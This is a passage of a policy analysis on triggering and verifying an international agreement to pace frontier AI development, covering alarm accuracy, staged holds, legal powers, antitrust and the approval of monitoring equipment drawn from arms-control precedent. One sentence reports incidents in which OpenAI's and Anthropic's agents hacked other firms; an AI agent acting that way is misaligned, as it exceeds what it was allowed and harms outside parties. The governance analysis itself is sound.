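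Frequent revision helps keep a threshold accurate. If progress is tenfold a year, a threshold that officials review annually is ten times too high just before each review, while one they review every two months is about 1.5 times too high. But revision can't fix a threshold that measures the wrong thing. Developers can make a model more capable without further training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold regimes attach no obligation to this kind of computing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of a flawed proxy, because it covers only the first stage of training, and later training and computing at the time of use now matter more. It adds that specialised models may be dangerous despite poor scores on general tests.

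The threshold's level is also hard to justify. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which cap training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Scher and colleagues, who chose the lowest cap, call their numbers guesses that need further study. The figures developers report may also be wrong, and none of the three jurisdictions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines has an independent technical way to check them.

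Training compute is too loosely connected to danger to activate the agreement by itself. It is still useful for choosing which models to test, as long as officials can add smaller models that look dangerous.

The tests that follow have a similar weakness. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a test with a fixed computing budget may miss what newer models can do with more. A model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed in a week. The annex on testing should therefore state the budget and require testers to raise it until extra computing stops improving the model's results.

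### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose the institutes carry out 1,000 reviews, and the danger is real in 5 percent of them. If a test catches 90 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless cases, it will flag 45 of the 50 dangerous models, but also 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 percent, are right.

A second test with the same accuracy can help if its errors are independent of the first test's. The parties then have to decide whether one alarm is enough to activate the agreement.

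| Rule for activation | Dangers caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Share of activations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, one alarm | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two tests, either alarm | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |
| Two tests, both alarms | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

Requiring alarms from both tests raises the share of correct activations to 81 percent, but missed dangers rise from 5 to 9.5, so detection falls from 90 to 81 percent. If only one test raises an alarm, the two results cancel out and the chance of danger returns to 5 percent.

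Real tests are unlikely to be independent, because two laboratories may use the same questions or make the same mistake in interpreting the answers. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms and detected 90 percent of the dangers the first had detected, only 46 percent of the alarms raised by both tests would be correct. The second test should therefore use a different method, such as a trial with human participants if the first test was automated.

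The result also depends on which models the institutes review. If an outdated compute threshold brought in so many ordinary models that only 1 percent of reviews involved a real danger, a single alarm would be right about 8 percent of the time.

A 32 percent chance that the alarm is right can still justify activating the agreement. If activation causes the same loss whether or not the alarm is right, it is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent in a real case is more than about 3.1 times that loss. A short delay to one model could easily meet this threshold. Closing every large data center in two countries would need much stronger evidence.

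### Who or what decides

The parties can let the agreement activate automatically, ask an expert panel or hold a political vote. The times below are rough estimates.

| Procedure | Speed | Likely errors | How a party could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Hours or days after the data arrive | Activating on a harmless case; missing a danger the drafters did not foresee | Withholding data; staying just under the limit |
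| Expert panel | Days or weeks | Misreading the evidence; sharing a blind spot | Appointing loyal experts; delaying access |
| Political vote | Weeks or months | Putting national advantage ahead of the evidence | Voting no |

Automatic activation suits a readiness trigger, since the parties can specify in advance how many false alarms and successful attacks are acceptable for a tool. It is harder to use for a danger trigger. Barnett argues that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that benchmark scores are difficult to translate into a level of risk.

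Automatic activation can work for some incidents. Chatham House suggests agreeing on red lines in advance, so that crossing one would activate particular protocols, and recommends that governments' domestic emergency powers also start automatically. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) shows how to sort incidents with a series of questions, starting with whether AI was a cause. Later questions include how severe the harm is and whether containing it requires several countries. The answers determine whether the incident leads to international coordination, a lower-level alert or no international response. A near miss can still lead to an alert.

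Such a procedure needs somebody to supply the facts. Gomez and Machado stress in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that the trigger works only if it is clear who has which data at each point. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 became public when the company disclosed it. A company that feared activating a treaty might wait longer to disclose an incident, so the agreement needs reporting deadlines and protection for whistleblowers.

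A political vote gives activation the most legitimacy, but if each government must vote yes, the signed agreement commits them to little more than an unsigned draft would. For triggers based on danger, a reasonable compromise would be to let a panel's decision take effect unless both governments reject it. This would prevent either government from blocking activation alone while still letting them stop an obvious mistake together.

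### Starting in stages and stopping again

Activation does not have to be all or nothing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any worried member of staff be able to start a brief halt, with increasingly senior approval for longer ones. States could adapt this into three stages, here with illustrative time limits:

1. **One alarm.** The developer stops training and releasing the model in question for 14 days, and keeps all its records.
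2. **Two alarms, or a panel finding.** The limits apply to comparable models in every member state for 90 days, and inspectors begin visits.
3. **Continued danger.** The panel can renew the limits every 90 days unless both governments object.

With two tests, the first stage would catch nearly all the dangers in the example but also cause about 180 unnecessary holds. The second stage would start only about 50 times. A rival could abuse the first stage to slow a competitor, so the agreement should limit how many holds each party can request without a supporting finding from the panel.

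Time limits prevent a weak alarm from becoming a permanent ban, but they also let a developer withhold evidence and wait for the restrictions to expire. If restrictions instead last until everyone agrees to lift them, a country that is behind can keep its rival's work on hold by refusing to agree. Automatic expiry is the better default for the first stage because the hold is short and the evidence is thin, but the clock should stop while a developer withholds records. Later stages should end when the developer meets stated conditions, such as fixing the problem and passing the test it failed.

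*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys possible conditions for relaxing limits and counts ending an agreement as one form of relaxation. In its scenario, NATO's members and China have signed, but some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI. A long halt would give those countries time to catch up, so each review should also consider their progress.

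Lifting a limit is easier than undoing a delay in imposing one. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few, and that nobody can yet prove to another state that every copy is gone. The agreement therefore has to activate before training is complete. Dangerous abilities also spread. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If activation came that long after a closed model gained a dangerous cyber ability, the ability might already be available to the public.

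### When the parties dispute the evidence

A model dangerous enough to activate the agreement may also be extremely valuable. The country that has it will be tempted to call the alarm false, and its rival will be tempted to exaggerate the threat. The dispute will be hardest to settle over models that can automate AI research because, as Barnett observes, their danger may be less apparent than that of a model that can do immediate harm. Chatham House cites the contested origins of COVID-19 as an example of how missing evidence can feed political division after a crisis.

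The two-alarm rule could make this worse. If each side runs one of the tests and the country that owns the model suppresses half of its own laboratory's correct alarms, detection would fall from 81 percent to about 40 percent. Both sides should therefore have access to both tests, or a neutral laboratory should run one of them.

The parties can settle some disputes before they know whom the answer will favour, by choosing the tests, rehearsing on past incidents and agreeing that refusing access counts as an alarm. They can also let the first stage begin while the evidence is still disputed, so that no one can use the dispute to finish training. These rules work best for a capability that the parties know how to test. For an unfamiliar danger, the experts may disagree in good faith, and the treaty has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Putting it on the developer may leave a useful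 model unused for months, while putting it on the institutes lets training continue as they look for proof. A government may still refuse to act after a valid activation, but this would break its commitment because it would have no veto.

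## Getting domestic legal authority in place

A government can also break its commitment without wanting to, when its own law doesn't let it deliver what it promised. If the United States had promised China access to a data center in Texas and no statute required the owner to admit inspectors, the government would have to ask Congress to pass one while the deadline passed.

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998. The Commerce Department issued its rules at the end of 1999, and inspectors first visited American chemical companies in 2000. The law requires a warrant when an owner refuses entry, and it lets the President deny an inspection that could threaten national security. The national security exception would do more damage in an AI agreement, because a president could plausibly apply it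 to any leading data center. A three-year delay would also matter more, because a company can copy a model to another site far more easily than it can move a chemical plant.

### A checklist of powers

The table lists the powers the United States would need. China would need equivalent powers, and each government will want to see the other's in force before it opens its own sites.

| Power | What goes wrong without it | Who must grant it |
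|---|---|---|
| Order access to data centers | Owners turn inspectors away | Congress; a court issues the warrant if an owner objects |
| Require records and reports | Inspectors have nothing to compare their readings with | Congress, or an agency that already has a suitable statute |
| Stop a training run or switch off chips | The government can find a violation but cannot end it | Congress |
| Protect trade secrets | Companies go to court, or hand over as little as they can | Congress, through exemptions from public-records law, penalties for leaks and compensation |
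| Share classified findings | The government knows of a violation but cannot show its evidence | The President, who can delegate the decision to intelligence officials |
| Show foreign inspectors controlled technology | An inspector's ordinary work breaks export rules | The Commerce Department, through licences |
| Pay for equipment and staff | Nobody buys the approved devices | Congress, usually one year at a time |
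| Let competitors coordinate | Company lawyers forbid the talks | Congress for an exemption; the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for guidance |

Most of these powers need approval from Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Treaty ratification and agency procurement add further delays. Putting the powers in a single bill would therefore make sense. The executive branch can grant two of them alone, which is faster, but a new president can withdraw those two just as quickly.

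### "Radical Optionality"

The fullest argument for acquiring such powers early comes from two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the capacity to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
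2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such importance for national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption in the essay. The fourth assumption matters most for coordinating AI, and the slow start of chemical inspections supports it.

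Winter and Bullock first recommend gathering information. Companies would publish whatever is safe to publish and report more sensitive facts to a federal agency in confidence. Later, auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Employees who warned the agency of a serious danger would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire specialists before they need them, set security standards for AI developers, and wait to override state AI laws until a federal replacement is ready.

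A standby agreement needs a reporting duty that Congress has written into law, because a foreign government that relies on reports required under an executive order could lose them when the presidency changes hands. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea. But the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which some conservatives thought was the wrong legal basis, and the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

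The statute should leave definitions to an agency, which can update them. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. An access law would need the same flexibility to cover whatever devices an approval panel lists. However, Winter and Bullock note that the Supreme Court has been limiting how much Congress can delegate to agencies. Delegating to a panel with Chinese members would raise a harder legal question, so an American agency would probably have to formally adopt each of the panel's decisions.

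The new capacity might sit unused. Winter and Bullock concede that most of it would be redundant if AI progress levelled off. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping with a change this large justifies a measure's cost, and they would have governments spend almost without limit. Nearly every measure passes that test, so it doesn't help governments choose between them. Winter and Bullock also treat money as the main constraint, but legislators' time and security-cleared engineers are harder to find. Unused capacity also decays, because good people leave jobs in which they have nothing to do.

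A second worry is that the plan suits the AI industry, which gets light regulation now in return for oversight that future legislators may never impose. Winter and Bullock accept that companies put their shareholders first, and that an industry group cannot force a defector to follow its rules. Bullock (2026) adds that companies might prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. This argument is convincing for reporting duties, because they cost companies little. It is less convincing for a power to put a rival state's equipment inside a data center, which Winter and Bullock do not propose. They think a treaty banning frontier AI development would be bad policy, but they favour rules that apply only once a stated condition occurs. Congress could write an access law that applies only once an agreement takes effect, so companies would bear almost no cost until then.

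Winter and Bullock take most seriously the objection that new powers will concentrate control in the government, so they leave expanded emergency powers off their list. They believe the Department of War has already abused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Their safeguards are oversight by elected politicians and a requirement that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. A president could also abuse inspection powers, for instance by sending inspectors to harass a company that had criticised him. Requiring warrants would help, though they take time, and so would a ban on using what inspectors learn for any other purpose. A reader's comment under Bullock's article points to another weakness. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC is no longer politically independent, and the president can now fire its members at will.

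### What current AI laws offer a foreign party

The European Union already has several of the powers on the checklist. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

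Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access to a model may include its source code and weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's employees can see. The Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which helps keep the tests secret from the host. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

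Article 78 of the AI Act could also let a foreign government benefit, because it allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. A British regulator could probably get such an arrangement. A Chinese regulator would find it much harder, and so might an American one if the information came from a Chinese company.

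The Commission's evaluation power is limited more tightly by purpose. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two permitted purposes: checking compliance with the Act when other information is insufficient, and investigating systemic risks in the EU. Enforcing a training cap agreed between Washington and Beijing is neither, so the EU would need new legislation to help with it. Keeping a model off the European market also wouldn't stop a developer from training it elsewhere, such as in Texas.

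*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act, as it stands, covers the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked other firms, and that some argue an exemption for research excludes such testing. If they are right, the exemption could also cover the internal development that a pacing agreement would most need to monitor.

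The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit's parent body, the AI Office, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That would be about five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, which is too slow for an agreement with a 14-day first stage.

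American states have chosen disclosure instead of access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The bill text from the California Legislature also requires them to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those summaries would interest a foreign government most, but they are confidential, and the law exempts them from public-records requests, according to CalMatters. Developers can also redact trade secrets and national-security matters from what they publish, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

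California's penalties are small. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections as they narrowed the bill. The stricter duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company of that size the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

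| Law | What it compels | Who sees the result | Value to a foreign party |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Access to models, code, weights and hosting infrastructure | The Commission and its experts | High, but only with a confidentiality arrangement and on questions the Act covers |
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | The public sees the frameworks; the state sees the rest | Background information |
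| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports | The public sees the frameworks; the state receives the reports | Background information |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditor and the state may release | Possibly useful if the agreement recognises the auditors |

None of these state laws gives a foreign inspector the right to enter a data center. California could not offer that right by itself, because the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. The Illinois audits come closest to verification, since the auditors will already know the companies and their systems. But an annual audit can miss a training run that starts and finishes between visits, and the auditors would need new instructions to check compliance with a treaty's limits as well as state law.

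### When competitors agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, but if four companies agree to wait, a customer can argue that they conspired to hold back better products, much as a cartel limits its output.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. On September 18, two days after that report, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to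 an illegal agreement. Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, but future plaintiffs could cite a signed pacing agreement.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers on the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to develop could also use the meetings to discuss prices or keep out newcomers. Regulators can use guidance to tell companies what the government will leave alone, but this cannot stop a customer from suing, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can normally collect three times the damages.

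How much antitrust protection companies need depends on what they want to do together. For sharing safety information, Winter and Bullock suggest either a safe harbour or guidance, and guidance may well be enough. For a shared limit on development, companies would need stronger protection. Congress could copy an existing law on joint research, which limits plaintiffs to their actual damages if the partners have notified the government of their venture. Or it could impose the limit on every company directly, as Amodei now proposes. Companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A statute would also support an international agreement better, because a voluntary pact leaves out any company that declines to join.

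### Access without a statute

For now, outsiders have access to American AI companies mainly by invitation. A June 2026 executive order arranged for national security agencies to see the models with the strongest cyber capabilities before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

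The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which Trump and six companies signed in September, is also voluntary. It calls for outside audits, board oversight and an internal team at each company to check the company's own controls, according to Mascellino. Basu reports that the accord says laws might eventually make sense, and that Amodei called it only "a start".

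At first the accord had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will only "aim" to hold a board review by the January date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

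The accord sets no penalty for companies that miss these dates. Companies also set their own internal standards, so an auditor could approve controls that work as designed but are too weak. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the arrangements for outside assessment and asks who audits the auditors, though her firm sells accredited assurance and would gain from stricter rules. The accord gives foreign governments no right to see an audit. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centers where monitoring equipment would have to be installed, did not sign.

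The task force that oversees the accord could still reduce the companies' antitrust risk. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the task force's leaders include the FTC chairman, so one of the two federal antitrust enforcers is involved when the companies meet to set standards. That makes a federal case against the companies unlikely, but it would not stop another suit by subscribers.

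Contracts give embedded evaluators much closer access. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff members of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with arrangements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

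These contracts bind only the parties that signed them. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can demand that an evaluator examine a particular training run, and a company can decline to renew an arrangement that has become embarrassing. The contracts may also make the evaluators less acceptable elsewhere. Before appointing an outside expert, the European Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

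A law that required this access, as Amodei proposes, could also stop companies from choosing their evaluators. If the law let evaluators report specified findings to an international body, a foreign government would get evidence from people already working inside the company, possibly before it was allowed to install equipment there. That government would still have to trust evaluators the United States had approved.

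## Agreeing in advance how monitoring equipment will be approved

A statute can oblige a company to admit approved monitoring equipment, but two rival governments have to approve it first. The host needs certification that the device is safe and does not leak the host's secrets, while the inspecting party needs authentication that the device reports truthfully. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes either task as relatively straightforward by itself. The two conflict because each party wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. An inspecting party that goes last could add a hidden transmitter after the host has finished checking, and a host that goes last could alter the readings.

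British and Norwegian officials ran into this conflict in a role-play in December 2008. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed host and the British played inspectors who had to confirm that the host was dismantling a bomb. The inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container to be sure the reading came from the bomb itself. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape, according to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010). An AI company could be just as suspicious of an engineer who asks to open a server rack to check a cable.

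### Showing the answer and hiding the measurement

An information barrier lets the inspecting party see an agreed result but not the measurement behind it. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk 2007) defines it as a combination of technology and procedures. In an AI data center, a barrier might display only "matches the declared model" or "does not match".

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed such a barrier in the Trilateral Initiative, which began in September 1996. The two countries wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium they no longer needed for weapons, without its inspectors learning how the weapons worked. A joint working group concluded that all the available measuring methods could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The group therefore reduced the measurement to checking whether plutonium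 was present, whether it had at most one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons-grade material, and whether its mass was above an agreed minimum.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the device. Simple computers without hard drives analyse readings from radiation detectors in a shielded enclosure, and the operator can only press switches. In open mode, used for unclassified samples, inspectors can see all the data. In secure mode, used for classified samples, the device shows only a yes or no, and a separate circuit erases the memory by cutting the power if anyone breaks in. The detectors and computers work the same way in both modes, so inspectors who have watched the device measure unclassified samples correctly have some reason to trust it with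 classified ones.

The barrier also hides the causes of faults. Two prototypes built by American experts had intermittent problems that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where the engineers could have seen the diagnostic data. Langner and colleagues suggest letting the host read error codes through a one-way link, which it could not use to tamper with the device. Monitoring equipment for AI would need a similar rule for interpreting failed checks. Before engineers design the display, the parties should decide which error codes each of them may see.

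### Two nuclear devices that never entered service

By the time the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, its working group had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying the plutonium. But the group had not settled how inspectors could be sure nobody had tampered with the equipment, or what would happen if a reading looked wrong. If the IAEA built the device, the two states might need up to 18 months to review it. The group preferred that the states build several copies. The IAEA would take away a sample to examine and seal the rest.

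New governments in Washington and Moscow declared the work a success and left each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) notes that those negotiations never took place. Cliff and colleagues explain that the United States wanted to submit whole weapon cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Scientists kept working on the device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

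Britain and Norway began designing a simpler barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not legally help it learn to make them, so the engineers used no secret information. The UK government says the teams started with a substitute material, cobalt-60, so that they could discuss every technical problem freely. Their battery-powered box uses standard commercial parts and checks only whether the proportion of plutonium-239 in a sample is above an agreed threshold.

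The engineers wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in code much closer to machine instructions, to learn which version another country could check more easily. They tested the box on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and again in 2014 after improving the analysis. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still describes the box as a research tool that would be hard to use in the field.

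Norway and the United Kingdom struggled with authentication even in their exercises. In the first round, in 2008 and 2009, the players only pretended to authenticate the inspectors' equipment because doing it properly was too difficult. In December 2010, the British hosts would not discuss how their containers were built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether a seal would hold or whether the host could fool the radiation detector. The two countries concluded that equipment developed without a particular treaty in mind may not be readily usable. Pre-building carries the same risk, because an approval panel could spend years on a device that does not suit the places where hosts would have to install it.

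Test samples are easier to find for AI monitoring equipment than for these nuclear devices. Langner and colleagues had trouble finding samples that resembled the secret material but were safe to show to inspectors. AI engineers can test with models that anyone may download, running on public data, and both sides can know the correct answer in advance. But a host can change what its computers are doing in seconds, whereas the radiation from plutonium follows from its composition, so an AI device has to report accurately all the time, not only during a visit.

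### Cameras and chemical analysers in regular use

The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. It limited the cameras' ground resolution, which the text published by the Government of Canada defines as the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground can still be told apart. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the finest permitted resolution was 30 centimeters. Members had to certify each new aircraft and its sensors, which meant that experts from many countries inspected them together and confirmed that they complied.

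When film became obsolete, members could keep the resolution limit but needed new rules for digital equipment. In 2005, flights still relied on black-and-white film and 1960s camera technology, and the working group on sensors had not functioned for more than seven years. OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010) describes how the revived group tested procedures before making them rules. The group held flight trials of infrared sensors in Turkey and Sardinia and questioned seven camera manufacturers. In 2008 it gave all its members several digital cameras' images of the same test target. The digital rules were complete by June 2010, about three years after the group turned to digital cameras.

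Agreed rules did not prevent political disputes over the cameras. In 2014, the US Congress required at least 30 days' warning before the government approved any new Russian aircraft or sensor, and a year later it tripled the period. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested in 2016 that Russia could process digital images to gain an unfair advantage. Bell and Wier (2019) reply in *Open Skies Treaty* that Russia could process commercial satellite images in the same way.

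In September 2018, experts from 23 countries examined a Russian Tu-214 aircraft for certification under the Open Skies Treaty. Its digital camera was already approved for use on two other Russian aircraft, but the United States refused to sign and gave no explanation. It was the only country to refuse, and certification had to be unanimous, Reif (2018) writes in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*. The United States signed eight days later, on September 24, according to TASS. It left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, after wider disputes about compliance.

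The delay in 2018 was short, but one government blocked an aircraft without identifying a fault. An AI agreement should require a party that refuses a device to name the requirement the device fails and describe a test the other side can repeat. The stakes would also be higher than under Open Skies, where the equipment flew overhead for a few days and every member could obtain the pictures. A network tap would stay in the host's building for years, close to some of its most valuable secrets.

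The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most practical approval system of the four. Its members approved a list of inspection equipment in May 1997, within weeks of the convention taking effect. An inspected country must let inspectors bring in anything on the list that they need. It may examine the equipment at the point of entry while the inspectors watch, and reject any item that does not match its approved description or lacks the proper documents and markings. The inspectors' main chemical analyser has a mode that reports only matches with an agreed library of chemicals, which acts as an information barrier by keeping a company's other products hidden.

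Inspectors have worked with this list for nearly three decades, so advance approval can last. The convention's members had easier conditions, though, because they were approving mature laboratory instruments that a neutral organisation owns and keeps between inspections. The AI devices would be new, and they would stay in the hosts' buildings every night without inspectors present.

### The procedure, step by step

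MacArthur and colleagues propose a way for both parties to gain confidence in the same device. The parties develop it together and make several copies. The host certifies all the copies, and the inspecting party then picks one at random for use and at least one more to take home and examine. The host is therefore the last to handle the working device in private, but it doesn't know which copies the inspecting party will take apart. The table extends this idea to the whole life of a device.

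| Step | Who signs | What the signature confirms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Performance requirements | Both governments | They will accept a device that meets the requirements |
| 2. Joint or open design | The chief engineer on each side | The engineers have seen the complete design and understand every part |
| 3. Test data | A laboratory from each side | The data resemble real use and contain no secrets |
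| 4. Hostile testing | The leader of each attack team, then the panel | The teams have reported every attack they tried; the panel adds the design to the list |
| 5. Random selection | The host for all copies, then the inspecting party | The copies are safe to use; the choice was random and the examined copies match the design |
| 6. Seals and custody | Both parties at every handover | The seals are intact and the record of who held the device is complete |
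| 7. Re-approval after updates | Both laboratories, then the panel | The parties know what changed, and the device has passed the relevant tests again |
| 8. Withdrawal | Either party for a suspension; the panel for permanent removal | The evidence of a leak or false report meets the agreed standard |

The first four steps approve a design and happen once, while selection and sealing are repeated for each batch of devices. The short technology clause outlined earlier gave the panel 60 days to test a proposed tool, which looks unrealistic given that the Trilateral Initiative's experts feared a review could take 18 months. The deadline would be workable if the 60 days started only when a party submitted a finished design with its test data and the results of the first attacks.

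**Design.** MacArthur and colleagues would bar both parties from including a "black box", meaning any part that the other side does not fully understand. Most of their other principles also help both parties, including simplicity, minimal functions and components that anyone can inspect. If engineers from rival states are not allowed to work together on security hardware, one side or a neutral university could publish a complete design for both to examine. Baker and colleagues call for highly vetted, open-source designs of this kind for the security features in AI chips.

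**Test data.** Joint field trials can supply realistic data, but testers also need cases with known answers. Langner and colleagues propose an electronic simulator that imitates the signals from a radiation detector, so that inspectors can test the equipment without relying on samples the host controls. The AI equivalent would replay recorded network traffic, some of it from simulated violations. Each party could contribute a random number to set the order of the cases, so that neither could predict the next one.

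In hostile testing, one team should try to steal the host's secrets through the device, and another should try to make the device report falsely. Many of the people best qualified for this work for intelligence agencies, and an agency that finds a weakness may keep it secret to use later. A signed statement that a team has reported everything cannot rule this out. Both sides should therefore also hire an independent team and offer it a large reward for each working attack. They should give less weight to a test that finds no weakness than to one that does.

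**Seals and custody.** The inspecting party depends on seals because it cannot guard equipment in another country's building around the clock. A broken seal shows only that someone has opened the enclosure, so the parties also need to agree in advance how to respond. If a technician breaks a seal during a fire, for example, the host could move the device to a locked room with a camera and replace it with a sealed spare.

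**Updates.** A device should load new software only if both parties have cryptographically signed it. A small repair could go through a shorter set of tests, while a change to what the device records would go back to the design step. Urgent repairs need a faster route because the host could exploit a known weakness during a long review. The parties could allow such a repair for 30 days while testing continued, if a different tool monitored the same chips. Moving an approved device to a new site should require only an installation check. Otherwise each new site would give a government another chance to refuse approval, as the third Russian aircraft did.

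If a device's approval is suspended, neither party should repair or remove it alone, because it may contain evidence of how someone defeated it. The two sides could seal it together and send it to a neutral laboratory. They should also recall a random sample of the same model from other sites, since an attack that works on one device probably works on the rest.

### Requirements for a device that does not exist

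Requirements written before a device exists should specify what it must achieve and leave the design to engineers. If a treaty required every network tap to use a particular processor, and researchers later found a way to read secrets from that processor, no tap could be both secure and compliant until the treaty was amended. If the treaty only required taps to detect any change in the recorded data, engineers could switch processors without an amendment.

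Performance requirements are also easier for rivals to discuss. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, argue that governments can cooperate on high-level rules for testing AI systems without disclosing the engineering that gives them an advantage. The requirements for a network tap might begin like this, with illustrative figures:

- It records at least 99.99 percent of the traffic.
- It reports a false mismatch less than once in a million checks.
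- It slows the host's work by less than 1 percent.
- It sends out nothing except the agreed record.

Testers can measure the first three. To show with 95 percent confidence that false mismatches occur less than once in a million checks, they need about 3 million checks in a row without one. A device that produced one false mismatch per million checks on average would have only a 5 percent chance of achieving this. A busy data center could supply enough traffic for the test quickly.

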